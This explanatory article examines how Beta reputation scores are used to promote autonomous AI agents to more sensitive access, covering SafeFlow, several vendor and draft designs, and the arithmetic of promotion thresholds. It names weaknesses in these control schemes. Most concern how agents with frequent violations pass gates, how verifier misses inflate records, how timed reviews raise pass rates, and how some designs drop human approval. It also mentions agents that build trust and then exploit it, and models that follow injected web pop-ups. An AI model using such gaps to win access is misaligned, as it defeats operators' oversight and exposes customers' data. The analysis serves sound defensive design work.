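# Beta reputation scores for promoting autonomous agents to higher access levels

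## Track records, access levels and the Beta distribution

A beta reputation score estimates how often a person or program will behave well, using only counts of past successes and failures. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) introduced the method for online marketplaces, where buyers must decide whether to send money to strangers. Some recent designs for autonomous software agents (programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks and use tools with little supervision) use it to decide whether an agent with a good record should get access to more sensitive information.

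Suppose a retailer runs an agent that gathers competitors' prices from public websites, and the log shows three hundred operations with no violation. The agent then requests access to customers' order histories for a new task. Whoever reviews the request has to decide how well the agent's record on public pages predicts its behavior with private data. The record is some evidence in the agent's favor, because an agent that regularly followed malicious instructions hidden in web pages would probably have committed a violation by now. But public pages contain nothing worth leaking, so the agent has never had the chance to leak private data, which is the violation the retailer fears most.

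*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives this request a formal setting. SafeFlow is a protocol that controls how information moves between users, agents and outside tools. Every party and every piece of information has a whole-number access level. A smaller number means a more trusted party or more sensitive information. An agent at level 3 can read level-3 information and act on it. It can also read level-4 information, which comes from a less trusted source, but must not act on it without a further check. It cannot see level-2 information.

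If the price agent is at level 3 and the order histories are at level 2, the task stalls. The verifier, a highly trusted component, can then either release a version of the records with only what the task needs or promote the agent to level 2. Promotion is a much bigger step because it gives the agent access to level-2 information in general, in this task and in later ones.

Operators have a practical reason to widen an agent's access gradually. Giving full access on the first day exposes everything to an agent nobody has watched, and requiring human approval for every step loses much of the benefit of having an agent. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a paper on agents that change after receiving permissions, describes expanding autonomy after good performance as common practice in governance frameworks. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)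 and five partner agencies published joint guidance on adopting autonomous agents. CISA (2026) lists privilege escalation (an agent gaining more access than it should have) among the risks. The trade outlet TechInformed reports that the agencies tell organisations to begin with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before expanding an agent's autonomy.

Access levels can govern actions as well as information. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for running large computer networks in which an agent at level 0 suggests a repair and a human carries it out. By level 3, the agent acts alone on approved kinds of incident. These levels are numbered in the opposite direction from SafeFlow's. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. A reputation score above a threshold is one possible ground for granting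 them.

The retailer still has to decide whether the old record bears on the new access. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this an explicit step, in which someone or something must evaluate the evidence against the access the agent would have after the change. Observations that were valid when the system recorded them may no longer apply. A beta reputation score is a good way to count observations if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't include this step.

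### The arithmetic of a track record

Assume for now that the agent has a true success rate *p*, the share of its operations that would turn out free of violations if one could watch it forever. Nobody knows *p*. A Beta distribution is a curve over all the values *p* could take between 0 and 1, high over the plausible values and low over the implausible ones. Two positive numbers, alpha and beta, fix its shape:

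$$f(p) \propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; a constant makes the area under the curve equal 1.

Before any evidence arrives, we have to assume a distribution, called the prior. The usual choice is the uniform prior, alpha = beta = 1. Both exponents in the Beta density are then zero, so the curve is flat and every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

Now the agent completes some operations, *r* successes and *s* violations. If its true rate is *p*, the probability of that exact sequence is $p^r(1-p)^s$. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior by this probability, and since both are powers of *p* and 1 − *p*, the exponents simply add:

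$$\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Beta}(\alpha+r,\ \beta+s)$$

That is the whole update. Each success adds 1 to alpha, each violation adds 1 to beta, and the result (the posterior) is another Beta distribution, ready for the next operation. Its mean and variance are

$$\text{mean}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}$$

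The score is the posterior mean, which is also the probability, under the model, that the agent's next operation will succeed. SafeFlow compares the score with a threshold, which is 0.98 in Li and colleagues' example. The variance measures how widely the curve spreads around the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to read because it is on the same scale as *p*.

Jøsang and Ismail work through a case with seven good outcomes and one bad. Starting from the uniform prior, that gives Beta(8,2), with a mean of 8/10 = 0.8. The raw success rate is higher, 7/8 = 0.875. The gap comes from the prior, which acts like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added to the record. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021), a survey, reads alpha and beta in the prior in just this way, as the numbers of good and bad interactions one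 expects beforehand. (Jøsang and Ismail call 0.8 the "most likely value" of the success rate. Strictly, it is the average; the curve peaks at 0.875.)

An operator could give the prior more weight. Jøsang's later tutorial *Trust and Reputation Systems* treats the prior's total weight as an adjustable number, normally 2, and notes that a larger weight makes new observations count for less. With a weight of 20, split evenly as Beta(10,10), the same seven successes and one failure would give a mean of only 17/28, or about 0.61.

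After eight observations, the estimate of the true rate is still uncertain, whichever prior is used. Beta(8,2) has a standard deviation of 0.12 and gives a probability of about 44% that the true rate is below 0.8. The mean alone does not show this uncertainty. For example, an agent with eight successes and no violations, Beta(9,1), has the same mean of 0.9 as an agent with 89 successes and nine violations, Beta(90,10). The figures in the table are calculated from the formulas with the uniform prior.

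| Posterior | Record | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that true rate is below 0.8 | Certainty (Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | none | 0.5 | 0.289 | 80% | 0 |
| Beta(8,2) | 7 successes, 1 violation | 0.8 | 0.121 | 44% | 0.54 |
| Beta(9,1) | 8 successes, 0 violations | 0.9 | 0.090 | 13% | 0.68 |
| Beta(90,10) | 89 successes, 9 violations | 0.9 | 0.030 | 0.3% | 0.84 |

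The agent with the clean record might be nearly perfect, or it might fail one time in four and have had a lucky start. The agent with nine violations almost certainly succeeds about nine times in ten. An operator might reasonably prefer either one, depending on how much harm a violation does. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011) illustrate the difference in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* by comparing one good outcome in two with a hundred in two hundred. Both give the same probability, so they record certainty as a separate number.

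The last column of the table uses the definition of certainty in Wang and Singh. Start from the flat line of the uniform prior, which stands for knowing nothing. As evidence comes in, the curve rises above that line in some places and sinks below it in others. Certainty is the area between the curve and the line where the curve is higher:

$$c = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 |f(p)-1|\,dp$$

Certainty runs from 0 (no evidence) towards 1. More evidence raises it if the mix of good and bad outcomes stays the same. Wang and Singh compare five good outcomes in ten with fifty in a hundred and give certainties of 0.46 and 0.70. Their formula yields about 0.45 and 0.76, so the increase is more reliable than the exact figures. Conflict in the evidence lowers certainty. Four outcomes that all agree give 0.54, while two good and two bad give 0.29. An earlier measure by Jøsang depends only on the number of outcomes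 and gives 0.80 in both cases.

An agent with a bad record can also have high certainty. Eight violations and no successes would give the same 0.68, because the curve would be just as far from flat, but concentrated at the other end. Anyone deciding on a promotion therefore needs both the mean and the certainty.

Wang and Singh also tested their measure on ratings of five Amazon sellers, predicting each rating from the earlier ones. For all five sellers, the prediction errors were smaller than with a plain average or Jøsang's version. The test is limited because the sellers all offered the same film soundtrack and, as Wang and Singh note, marketplace ratings skew positive.

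### From online sellers to agent logs

Jøsang and Ismail presented the beta reputation system at an electronic commerce conference in Bled, Slovenia, in June 2002. They were concerned with enforcing deals between strangers on the internet. When such a deal goes wrong, it is often unclear which country's courts have jurisdiction, and suing can cost more than the contract was worth. A public record of past dealings can partly make up for weak enforcement. It helps buyers choose sellers, and it gives sellers a reason to behave well, because future buyers will see how they acted.

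Their feedback is richer than a tick or a cross. After a transaction, each party reports a pair of numbers (*r*, *s*), for satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and these need not be whole. A buyer who was half pleased might report (0.5, 0.5). A central service adds up all the *r* values and all the *s* values about a seller, and the score is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

which is the posterior mean again, with the uniform prior built in. The paper offers further parts as options. The service can discount feedback from raters who themselves have poor reputations, give more weight to feedback on high-value transactions, or let old feedback fade.

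Jøsang and Ismail state two conditions for the system. Feedback must be independent, so that no report counts twice, and the service must authenticate all participants, who must not be able to change identity. They do not claim to solve the identity problem and assume that some authentication mechanism is in place. Without one, a seller with a bad record could start afresh under a new name.

They also describe a fraud that shows why these conditions matter. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by rating each other favourably and by making honest sales. The sale fell through because the buyer grew suspicious, but nothing in the ratings had pointed to fraud. The ratings the men gave each other were not independent feedback, and their honest sales were a poor guide to what they would do when the price was high.

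Many buyers rate a seller on eBay, each with money at stake and each judging separately. Some ratings are unfair or careless, but the errors partly cancel. In SafeFlow, by contrast, the labels come from a verifier that reads the agent's log. Li and colleagues envision the verifier as a large language model with strong reasoning. It must hold a more trusted access level than any party it judges.

The operator's job is easier than a marketplace's in some ways. A verifier can go through every entry in the log, whereas buyers often leave no feedback. The operator also issues the agent's identity, so an agent finds it harder to escape a bad record than a seller who can open a new account. Jøsang contrasts ordinary access control, where a security manager writes down who may do what, with reputation systems, where the norms emerge from the community and nobody defines them precisely. A verifier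 with a written policy can therefore judge behavior against a clearer standard than a buyer can.

The operator loses the independence of the judges. If the verifier misses a certain kind of leak, it will probably miss it again, and the record will count every miss as a success. The verifier also doesn't receive the goods, unlike a buyer, who may discover weeks later that a painting was fake and report it. If a leak is discovered weeks later, the agent's score changes only if someone corrects the log.

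### What the model takes for granted

Adding up successes and violations treats each operation as a toss of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011), which uses the same uniform prior and update, calls the transactions between two agents independent Bernoulli trials, the formal term for repeated tosses of such a coin. Li and colleagues also treat each operation as a Bernoulli trial. Applied to an agent's log, this model assumes that the agent has one fixed success rate, that its operations are independent of one another, and that the labels are correct.

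A fixed rate means that *p* is the same from month to month, and the same on public pages as on customer records. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model, where agents have a fixed type, treat everyone alike, and are no more or less trustworthy when rewards or penalties change. This may suit a weather service, whose accuracy depends mostly on its equipment, but it suits the retailer's agent less well. Three hundred clean operations give a posterior mean of 301/302, or about 0.997, but that number describes work on public pages, and alpha and beta do not show what kind of work produced them. Jøsang says that trust has a scope, so trusting someone to look after a child does not mean trusting them to repair a car. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) builds scope into its design by giving an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill and requiring evidence of competence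 on that skill before a promotion. The drawback is that a skill the agent has never used starts without a record.

Independence means that each operation is a fresh test, but logged operations are often not independent, since an agent may run one routine many times. Suppose a hundred successful operations consist of ten batches of ten near copies, and each batch would have succeeded or failed as a whole. Counting each operation gives Beta(101,1) and a mean of 0.99. Counting each batch once, which better reflects the evidence, gives Beta(11,1) and a mean of 0.92. Only the first mean would pass a threshold of 0.98.

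Correct labels matter most over a long record, because adding more operations does not correct labeling errors. If an agent breaks a rule in one operation out of ten, and the verifier catches one violation in ten and never raises a false alarm, the log will show a violation in about one operation out of a hundred. As the record grows, the score settles near 0.99, well above SafeFlow's example threshold, even though the agent's true success rate is 0.9.

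## How published schemes promote and demote agents

Even with perfect labels, a score affects an agent's access only if a rule links the two. The rule must specify when reviews take place, how good the score must be, how far the agent moves and the penalty for a violation. Li and colleagues describe SafeFlow's rule in an appendix to their June 2025 preprint, in enough detail to apply it to the retailer's price agent.

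### Promotion in SafeFlow

Each piece of information in SafeFlow takes the level of whoever produced it. Li and colleagues start users and outside sources at level 3 and agents at level 2 in their experiments, and they fix the verifier at level 0. A web page is therefore less trusted than the agent reading it, so the agent cannot act on the page's contents without a check. Taken literally, this rule also prevents the agent from acting on the user's own instructions without a check, because they also arrive at level 3.

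When the access rules block a task, the verifier can change the level of the information, provided the content is harmless, relevant to the task, free of sensitive personal data, traceable through the log to its source and correctly labelled. For the retailer's order histories, the condition about personal data matters most. The verifier might approve a list of purchase dates and amounts, but not one with names and addresses. An agent that needs those details can get them only by being promoted.

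An agent becomes a candidate for promotion when it cannot finish a step because it lacks access to some information. The review then has four steps:

1. Take the agent's most recent 100 operations, across all its tasks.
2. Start from the uniform prior, Beta(1,1). Add a weight to alpha for each success and to beta for each violation, with larger weights for more sensitive information.
3. Calculate the posterior mean.
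4. If the mean exceeds the threshold (0.98 in the example), lower the agent's level number by one. Log the score, the agent's recent behavior and the verifier's reasons.

An operation counts as a violation if it has nothing to do with the task, or if its output is illegal, harmful or against policy. Every other operation counts as a success. An agent that copies down the wrong price during its task therefore still adds to its score, which measures rule-following and is a weak measure of competence.

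The price agent has 300 clean operations, of which the latest 100 count. If each one adds 1, the posterior is Beta(101,1), with a mean of 0.99, and the agent moves from level 3 to level 2, even though it has never handled anything private. At equal weights, 49 clean operations would have been enough to bring the mean above 0.98.

Li and colleagues want larger promotions to be based on longer records, so they require a window of 150, 200 or more operations for a promotion of two levels or more. The longer window counts older violations. For example, a leak 120 operations ago falls outside the usual window but inside one of 150. The longer window makes no difference for an agent with a short, clean record, because the rule sets no minimum number of operations and the threshold stays the same. Sixty clean operations give a score of 61/62, or 0.984, whether the window is 100 or 200.

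An agent could also avoid the longer window by moving up one level at a time. Li and colleagues do not mention restarting the count after a promotion. The operations that took the price agent from level 3 to level 2 are still in its window, and they would justify a move to level 1 as soon as a task called for it. The rule does not require the agent to show first that it behaves well at level 2. Restarting the count at each promotion would fix this, but good agents would move up more slowly.

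It is also unclear whether the verifier can refuse to promote an agent whose score passes the threshold. In their main text, Li and colleagues say that the score must pass before the verifier promotes the agent, so the verifier might still refuse. In the appendix, the verifier promotes any agent whose score is high enough. The difference matters because the scheme has no other point at which to consider whether an agent's record on public pages is relevant to private data. The rule has no step for a person's approval. It does limit promotion by requiring the verifier to have a smaller level number than any agent it judges, so with the verifier at level 0, no agent can rise above level 1.

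### Demotion in SafeFlow

A single violation is enough for demotion, and the score plays no part in it. The verifier immediately sets

$$\text{agent's new level} = \text{level of the mishandled information} + 1$$

The principle is that an agent that cannot safely handle information at some level must lose access to that level. Because the agent can only see information at its own level or at levels with larger numbers, the formula always demotes it by at least one level.

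Oddly, a worse leak can lead to a smaller demotion. If a level-1 agent leaks level-1 information, the most sensitive it can see, it falls to level 2 and can still read everything at that level. If it mishandles level-4 information, perhaps by following a malicious instruction on a public page, it falls to level 5.

It makes sense to take away everything from level 4 upward in sensitivity from an agent that public web pages can hijack, because such an agent is unsafe at every level. But while the formula counts failure with harmless material as evidence that an agent will fail with sensitive material, it doesn't count failure with sensitive material as evidence about less sensitive material. An agent that sends customers' payment details to a stranger loses only one level, even though it has arguably shown that it should handle nothing confidential.

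With the starting levels from the experiments, the rule can also stop an agent from seeing its user's instructions. An agent at level 2 that mishandles a level-3 web page falls to level 4. It can then no longer see the instructions, which are at level 3, unless the verifier releases a version of them. A false alarm from the verifier would have the same effect. Recovery then depends on the promotion rule, and the violation stays in the window for the next 100 operations. Li and colleagues do not add a waiting period.

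### What the SafeFlow experiments tested

Li and colleagues ran three sets of experiments. For the first, they built 332 scenarios, each with a screenshot, an instruction and criteria for a safe and correct response. In one, the user wants a tablet at the lowest possible price, and a pop-up on the shop's page offers 90% off in exchange for a Social Security number. Ten models that can process both images and text took part. Without SafeFlow, they took unsafe actions in 56% to 79% of scenarios and completed 5% to 31% correctly. With SafeFlow, no model took an unsafe action, and correct completions rose to between 92% and 99%. (The accompanying text gives 94% as the lower end, but two models fell below that.)

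Another set of 25 scenarios had two to five agents share a resource, such as a document that one agent fills with transcribed speech while another corrects the grammar. GPT-4.1 completed one scenario without SafeFlow and all of them with it. The remaining experiment used AgentHarm, an existing benchmark of harmful requests. With SafeFlow, the harm scores of all 14 models fell to zero, from between 3% and 82%.

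None of these experiments tests promotion. Li and colleagues give the prior and window they used and say that levels could change during the runs, but they report no trust scores, promotions or demotions. They also don't run SafeFlow with the reputation score switched off to see what it contributes. The starting levels alone could account for the drop in unsafe actions, because every web page begins one level below the agent in trust, so the verifier has to clear its contents before the agent acts on them.

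The results support using a language model to check information. The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the ten models tested. It took unsafe actions in 68% of scenarios when acting alone and in none when a second copy of itself served as verifier. Perhaps a model spots a trap more easily when it is looking for one than when it is busy with a task such as buying a tablet. The results don't show whether the same model can judge a record of 100 operations and what that record implies about new access. Testing this would require promoting agents based on their records and counting their violations at the new level.

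### Four other designs

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a knowledge base that agents write and review together. Access gives an agent the right to review other agents' entries and, later, to dispute entries that the group has accepted. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a blog post by the vendor AWS, describes a design that uses AWS's own cloud products. *Trust Graduation Protocol*, from another vendor, gomission.ai, presents version 0.1 of a scheme for assistants that draft emails, posts and other work for one person.

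The fourth design comes from *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), which proposes a way to turn an agent's history into recommendations about its authority. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It has no standing as an IETF standard and expires in March 2027.

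| Design and standing | Score | Minimum record | Threshold for promotion | Demotion | Human approval of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeFlow, Li and colleagues (preprint) | Beta mean, uniform prior, weighted, last 100 operations | None | Above 0.98, as an example | Immediate, to the information's level plus one | None; a language-model verifier acts |
| Deliberative Curation, Johnson (preprint) | Beta mean, uniform prior, fading evidence | A number of interactions, without a value | Two rising thresholds, without values | When the score falls too low; separate sanctions | None |
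| Graduated autonomy, AWS (vendor design) | Weighted average of five measures, 0 to 100, last 50 actions | Score above the threshold for the whole window | 46, 76 and 96 for the three higher tiers | Immediate for safety failures; otherwise at the tier's lower limit | None |
| Trust Graduation Protocol, gomission.ai (vendor design) | Beta distribution for each kind of action, prior Beta(2,2) | 10 decisions and a credible interval no wider than 0.35 | No value for the mean | Violations or repeated rejections halt the agent's side effects | Necessary for actions with outside effects |
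| Progressive Trust, Sato (individual draft) | Five separate scores, 0 to 1, starting at 0.5 | 20 sessions for each score | All five at or above levels that the operator sets | A recommendation, automatic in some cases | Always necessary |

The thresholds in the AWS row are calculated by adding the design's five-point safety margin to the bottom of each tier. For instance, an agent needs a score of 76 to enter the tier that starts at 71, but stays in it until its score falls back to 71. The margin stops an agent with a score near the boundary from gaining and losing access every few actions. SafeFlow has no such margin.

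### What counts as evidence

In SafeFlow, an agent can raise its score by doing more harmless work. gomission.ai prevents this by counting a draft only after a person approves, edits or rejects it. Neither the model's confidence nor success in a simulation counts as evidence. Each kind of action also has its own Beta distribution, so a long record of good drafts does not help an agent qualify to send email. In the retailer's case, a scheme like this could score work on public pages separately from work on customer records. However, evidence accumulates only as fast as a person makes decisions.

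In Johnson's scheme, alpha grows when the group accepts an agent's entry or when the agent's vote matches the final decision, and beta grows when the opposite happens, so the score measures agreement with other agents. If most of them run on the same language model and miss the same error, an agent that notices it loses reputation for voting against them. Johnson acknowledges that such agents do not judge independently and that open participation does not guarantee diversity.

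The AWS score is a weighted average of accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each) and efficiency (15%). An agent with a safety score of zero and perfect marks on everything else would get 80 out of 100, which falls in the second-highest tier, where agents can execute and modify things. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum safety score, and an agent that drops below it loses access whatever its total. AWS does not specify the minimum. Human rejections limit the safety score, so if operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score cannot exceed 70.

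Sato avoids the averaging problem by keeping five scores apart. They measure whether the agent's stated confidence matches what happens, whether it asks for human help at the right moments, whether it reaches its goals, how rarely it has to reverse its own actions, and whether it adapts after a refusal. Sato also provides a combined score for people to read, but does not allow it to be the only basis for automatically changing an agent's authority.

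Scoring an agent's requests for help can penalize it for asking when it should. If a person approves an escalation within 30 seconds, Sato treats it as trivial and marks the agent down slightly, so that agents cannot collect credit by asking about everything. But when an urgent request times out because nobody is available, the agent gets a strongly negative mark, which rules out a promotion recommendation for 30 days. An agent on a badly staffed night shift could lose its chance of promotion this way.

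### How long the record must be

Requiring a minimum number of observations accounts for part of the uncertainty that a mean leaves out. gomission.ai also sets a limit of 0.35 on the width of the credible interval, the range that contains the true rate with a given probability. Its description omits this probability. At the usual 95%, ten approvals and no rejections give Beta(12,2) and an interval from 0.64 to 0.98, which is 0.34 wide and just within the limit. With nine approvals and one rejection, the interval is 0.40 wide and the agent has to wait. It would pass with twelve approvals and one rejection.

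The interval-width test is only slightly stricter than a bare count, and a narrow interval can also surround a low approval rate. Ten rejections and no approvals would give the same width as ten approvals and no rejections. The design also needs a minimum mean, which the published description does not include.

Some projects use a plain count. Rig's *Trust Model*, the documentation of a small software project, requires 20 successful runs with no rollbacks (reversals of a change) before an agent moves up for a given class of task. Under SafeFlow's uniform prior, 20 clean operations would give a score of 21/22, or about 0.95, which is below 0.98. The AWS design requires the score to stay above the threshold for a window of 50 actions. Each score in that window also covers 50 actions, so a promotion draws on about 99 actions.

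A new agent has no record, so some schemes let it build one before its actions take effect. AIP is a project for controlling agents that manage computer clusters. In its documentation, *Agent Graduation Ladder*, a new agent submits requests that reviewers grade but the system does not carry out. Agents with good grades move to a level where people approve each action, and later to one where a policy approves each action. Shahid, Suttie and Black's *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) also includes a shadow mode, in which an organisation can evaluate a new agent before its outputs affect the real world.

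Unlike a record on public pages, this produces evidence about the task the access is for. It works better for actions than for reading. A cluster agent can propose a change without anyone making it, but the price agent has to read order histories to show how it handles them. The retailer would have to use invented customers or accept some exposure of real customers' data.

### Losing trust through inactivity

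Most of these designs take access away faster than they give it. Rig demotes an agent after one rollback it was responsible for, and AWS does so as soon as it detects a malicious instruction or a safety score below the minimum. The designs differ more in how they treat agents that have been idle but have done nothing wrong.

Johnson shrinks alpha and beta by the same factor, halving old evidence after about 69 rounds of the simulation. In that time, Beta(90,10) would become roughly Beta(45,5). The mean stays at 0.9, so an idle agent keeps any tier that depends on its score, but new evidence then moves the score faster. Ten failures in a row would lower the original score to 0.82 and the faded one to 0.75.

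Sato instead lets each score drift back to its starting value of 0.5. The score's distance from 0.5 must shrink by at least half every 30 to 60 days, depending on the score. In the draft's hypothetical example, a booking agent has scores between 0.82 and 0.93 after 30 sessions, and its human principal agrees to raise its authority. After 45 idle days, the scores are between 0.69 and 0.74. The agent keeps its new authority because none of the scores has fallen below the threshold for reducing it.

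The draft contradicts itself about agents with bad records. One provision forbids any score to rise without new evidence, but another lets scores below 0.5 drift up towards 0.5, so an agent could partly recover by waiting. With a half-life of 45 days, a score of 0.3 would rise to 0.4 after 45 days of inactivity.

### Whether a person has to approve

Sato requires a person to approve every increase in authority, and operators cannot turn this requirement off. gomission.ai requires this approval for actions that affect the outside world, such as external email, public posts and payments. The software may report that an agent seems ready, but it may not promote the agent by itself, however good its record. Rig applies a similar limit to its top tier, where a person must co-sign irreversible changes.

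SafeFlow and the AWS design have no such step, so an agent can reach full access on its score alone. The AWS design also reduces human oversight as an agent moves up. People approve high-risk actions in the second tier, review flagged anomalies in the third and look at the records afterwards in the fourth.

For demotions, delay is the bigger danger. An agent that has just leaked data can leak more before a decision is made. Sato is inconsistent here too. Its introduction allows operators to automate reductions after strongly negative events, but its detailed rules allow this only for the mildest class of recommendation. Under those rules, an agent would keep its authority after a serious event until a person approved the reduction, but might lose authority automatically after a minor one. SafeFlow demotes agents immediately, which looks safer on this point, although its formula for how far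 they fall is hard to defend.

### The one simulation

Of the four, only Johnson reports test results. Johnson simulates 100 agents that propose and vote on entries over 500 rounds, with 30 runs for each configuration. In the milder setting, 40% of agents vote honestly. The others include agents that approve everything, agents that copy the voter with the highest reputation, and agents that build up trust before exploiting it. In the harsher setting, 25% vote honestly.

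With the full protocol, 82.6% of accepted entries were good in the milder setting and 80.7% in the harsher one. With a simple majority vote, the shares were 79.1% and 74.0%. When Johnson removed only the reputation weights, the share of good entries fell by 3.2 and 6.9 percentage points, so reputation helped more when there were more bad agents. Hiding the votes until everyone had voted helped more than reputation did, by 8.2 and 8.6 points in the two settings.

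These figures concern how much each agent's vote should count. Scoring errors do less harm there than in decisions about access, because a bad agent with too much weight can still be outvoted, but one with access to customer records can leak them without anyone else's agreement. None of the configurations removes the tiers, and Johnson gives no separate results for the agents that build trust and then exploit it. The experiment therefore shows little about whether the tiers promote the right agents.

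The sanctions are also untested. Johnson says that no agent ever broke enough rules to trigger one, and runs without sanctions gave identical results. But Johnson's claim contradicts the reported results, which list 3.3% of honest or malfunctioning agents as wrongly sanctioned in the milder setting, even in the runs without sanctions.

Johnson also replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, the system in which users of X rate corrections to posts. The protocol agreed with the actual outcome 98.9% of the time, against 99.1% for a majority vote. Using past reliability improved agreement when there was little direct evidence about a note (99.5% against 98.0% for notes with 5 to 15 ratings), but reduced it when there was plenty (95.0% against 98.2% for notes with more than 200).

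## What a posterior-mean threshold lets through

Li and colleagues did not test promotion, but their rule is precise enough to calculate how often it would promote the wrong agent. Figures below without a named source are calculated from the Beta formulas, assuming the uniform prior and that every operation adds exactly 1 to alpha or beta.

### How much evidence a score of 0.98 takes

After *n* clean operations the posterior is Beta(1+*n*, 1), and the agent passes when

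$$\frac{1+n}{2+n}>0.98, \quad\text{that is, when } n>48$$

Forty-eight clean operations give a posterior mean of exactly 0.98, which does not exceed the threshold, so promotion becomes possible at the 49th. With *s* violations among *n* operations, the score exceeds the threshold when *s* + 1 < 0.02(*n* + 2). One violation therefore raises the minimum from 49 operations to 99, and each further violation adds another 50. In a full window of 100, an agent can pass with one violation (100/102, or 0.9804) but not with two (99/102, or 0.971).

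An agent can score above 0.98 when the probability that it follows the rules more than 98% of the time is only about 64%. After 49 clean operations, the posterior for the agent's true compliance rate is Beta(50,1), and the probability that this rate exceeds 0.98 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64. The rate has a 95% probability of exceeding 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.942, which is the 95% lower credible bound. At that level of confidence, the operator cannot rule out an agent that breaks a rule about once in every 17 operations.

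| Record | Score | Probability that true rate exceeds 0.98 | 95% lower credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 operations, no violations | 0.9804 | 64% | 0.942 |
| 100 operations, 1 violation | 0.9804 | 60% | 0.954 |
| 150 operations, 2 violations | 0.9803 | 58% | 0.959 |
| 200 operations, 3 violations | 0.9802 | 57% | 0.962 |
| 100 operations, no violations | 0.9902 | 87% | 0.971 |
| 148 operations, no violations | 0.9933 | 95% | 0.980 |

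The same posterior gives the chance that the agent stays clean after promotion. After *n* clean operations, the probability that the next *m* are all clean is (*n*+1)/(*n*+*m*+1). For an agent that has just passed with 49 clean operations, this is 50% for the next 50 operations and 33% for the next 100. An operator who wanted a 95% chance of 100 clean operations after promotion would need to see 1,899 clean operations before promoting the agent.

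There is still a case for using the mean. A decision about a single operation depends only on the probability of a violation on that operation, which the posterior mean gives. A promotion covers many operations, but SafeFlow demotes an agent at its first detected violation, so a wrong promotion might lead to only one violation. That could be acceptable if the worst outcome is an irrelevant search, but not if one operation can send the whole customer database to a stranger.

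For access of that kind, the operator could compare the threshold with the lower credible bound instead of the mean. An agent would then need 148 clean operations to establish a 95% probability that its true rate exceeds 0.98, or 235 operations if one was a violation. SafeFlow's window of 100 operations is too short for this, since even 100 clean operations give a lower bound of only 0.971. The operator would have to lengthen the window or lower the threshold.

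This gate also delays good agents. An agent with a true violation rate of 1%, half what the threshold allows, has a 61% chance of completing its first 49 operations without a violation, but only a 23% chance of completing its first 148 without one. If the retailer's agent handles a few order histories a day, the wait could last months.

A more favorable prior would shorten the wait, since the uniform prior gives only a 2% probability to rates above 0.98. But a Beta(*a*, 1) prior is equivalent to adding *a* − 1 clean operations to the agent's record. Starting from Beta(19, 1) would reduce the requirement from 148 clean operations to 130, and the operator would need some reason to credit the agent with 18 clean operations that nobody observed.

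A minimum record is simpler to explain than a credible bound, but the minimum has to be large enough. In *Earned Autonomy*, Schachter describes a scheme for his own agents that checks uncertainty as well as the mean, with uncertainty defined as 2/(*n*+2), where *n* is the amount of evidence. An agent can act without asking if its mean is at least 0.85 and its uncertainty is at most 0.15. Because uncertainty here depends only on *n*, the limit is in effect a minimum count, and 12 approvals satisfy it. With no rejections, those 12 approvals give a 95% lower bound of only 0.79. Matching the 148-operation requirement would require an uncertainty limit of about 0.013.

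Operators can also require more evidence at higher levels. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires both the number of test scenarios and the pass mark to rise with an agent's autonomy, but leaves engineers to choose the values. SafeFlow uses the same threshold for every level. If that threshold were raised to 0.99, an agent with no failures would need 99 operations to pass instead of 49, and at 0.995 it would need 199. With a window of 100 operations, however, no agent can score above 101/102, or about 0.9902, so a threshold of 0.995 would prevent all promotions.

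### How often bad agents pass

The probabilities so far describe an agent given its record. An operator choosing a threshold also needs to know how often an agent with a known defect would pass. An agent with a true violation rate of 2% has a 37% chance (0.98⁴⁹) of completing 49 clean operations in a row. At a rate of 5%, the chance is 8%.

| True violation rate | First 49 operations clean | Passes a single check after 100 operations | Passes at some point if checked after each of the first 100 operations | First 148 operations clean |
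|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 74% | 79% | 23% |
| 2% | 37% | 40% | 51% | 5% |
| 5% | 8% | 4% | 10% | 0.05% |

An agent with a 5% violation rate passes 4% of the time if the operator checks its score once, at the 100th operation. If the operator checks after every operation, the same agent passes 10% of the time, because its score only has to exceed the threshold once. The agent may gain access before its first violation.

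The more operations an agent performs, the more chances it has to pass. If the operator checks this agent only once every 100 operations, the probability that it passes at least one of the ten checks in 1,000 operations is 31%, and checking more often can only raise this probability. Li and colleagues say the score can be calculated "at any moment", and every blocked task can prompt a review. A busy agent could therefore have many reviews, and an outsider who can send it tasks could trigger one at a favorable moment.

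Screening many agents has a similar effect. If 20 agents each break a rule in 5% of operations, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them breaks no rules in its first 49 operations. When a team tries 20 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the cleanest log, that version may just have been lucky.

The mix of candidates also matters. Suppose an operator screens 1,000 agents, of which 100 have a violation rate of 1% and 900 have a rate of 5%. About 61 of the better agents and 73 of the worse ones would complete their first 49 operations without a violation, so most of the promoted agents would have the 5% rate.

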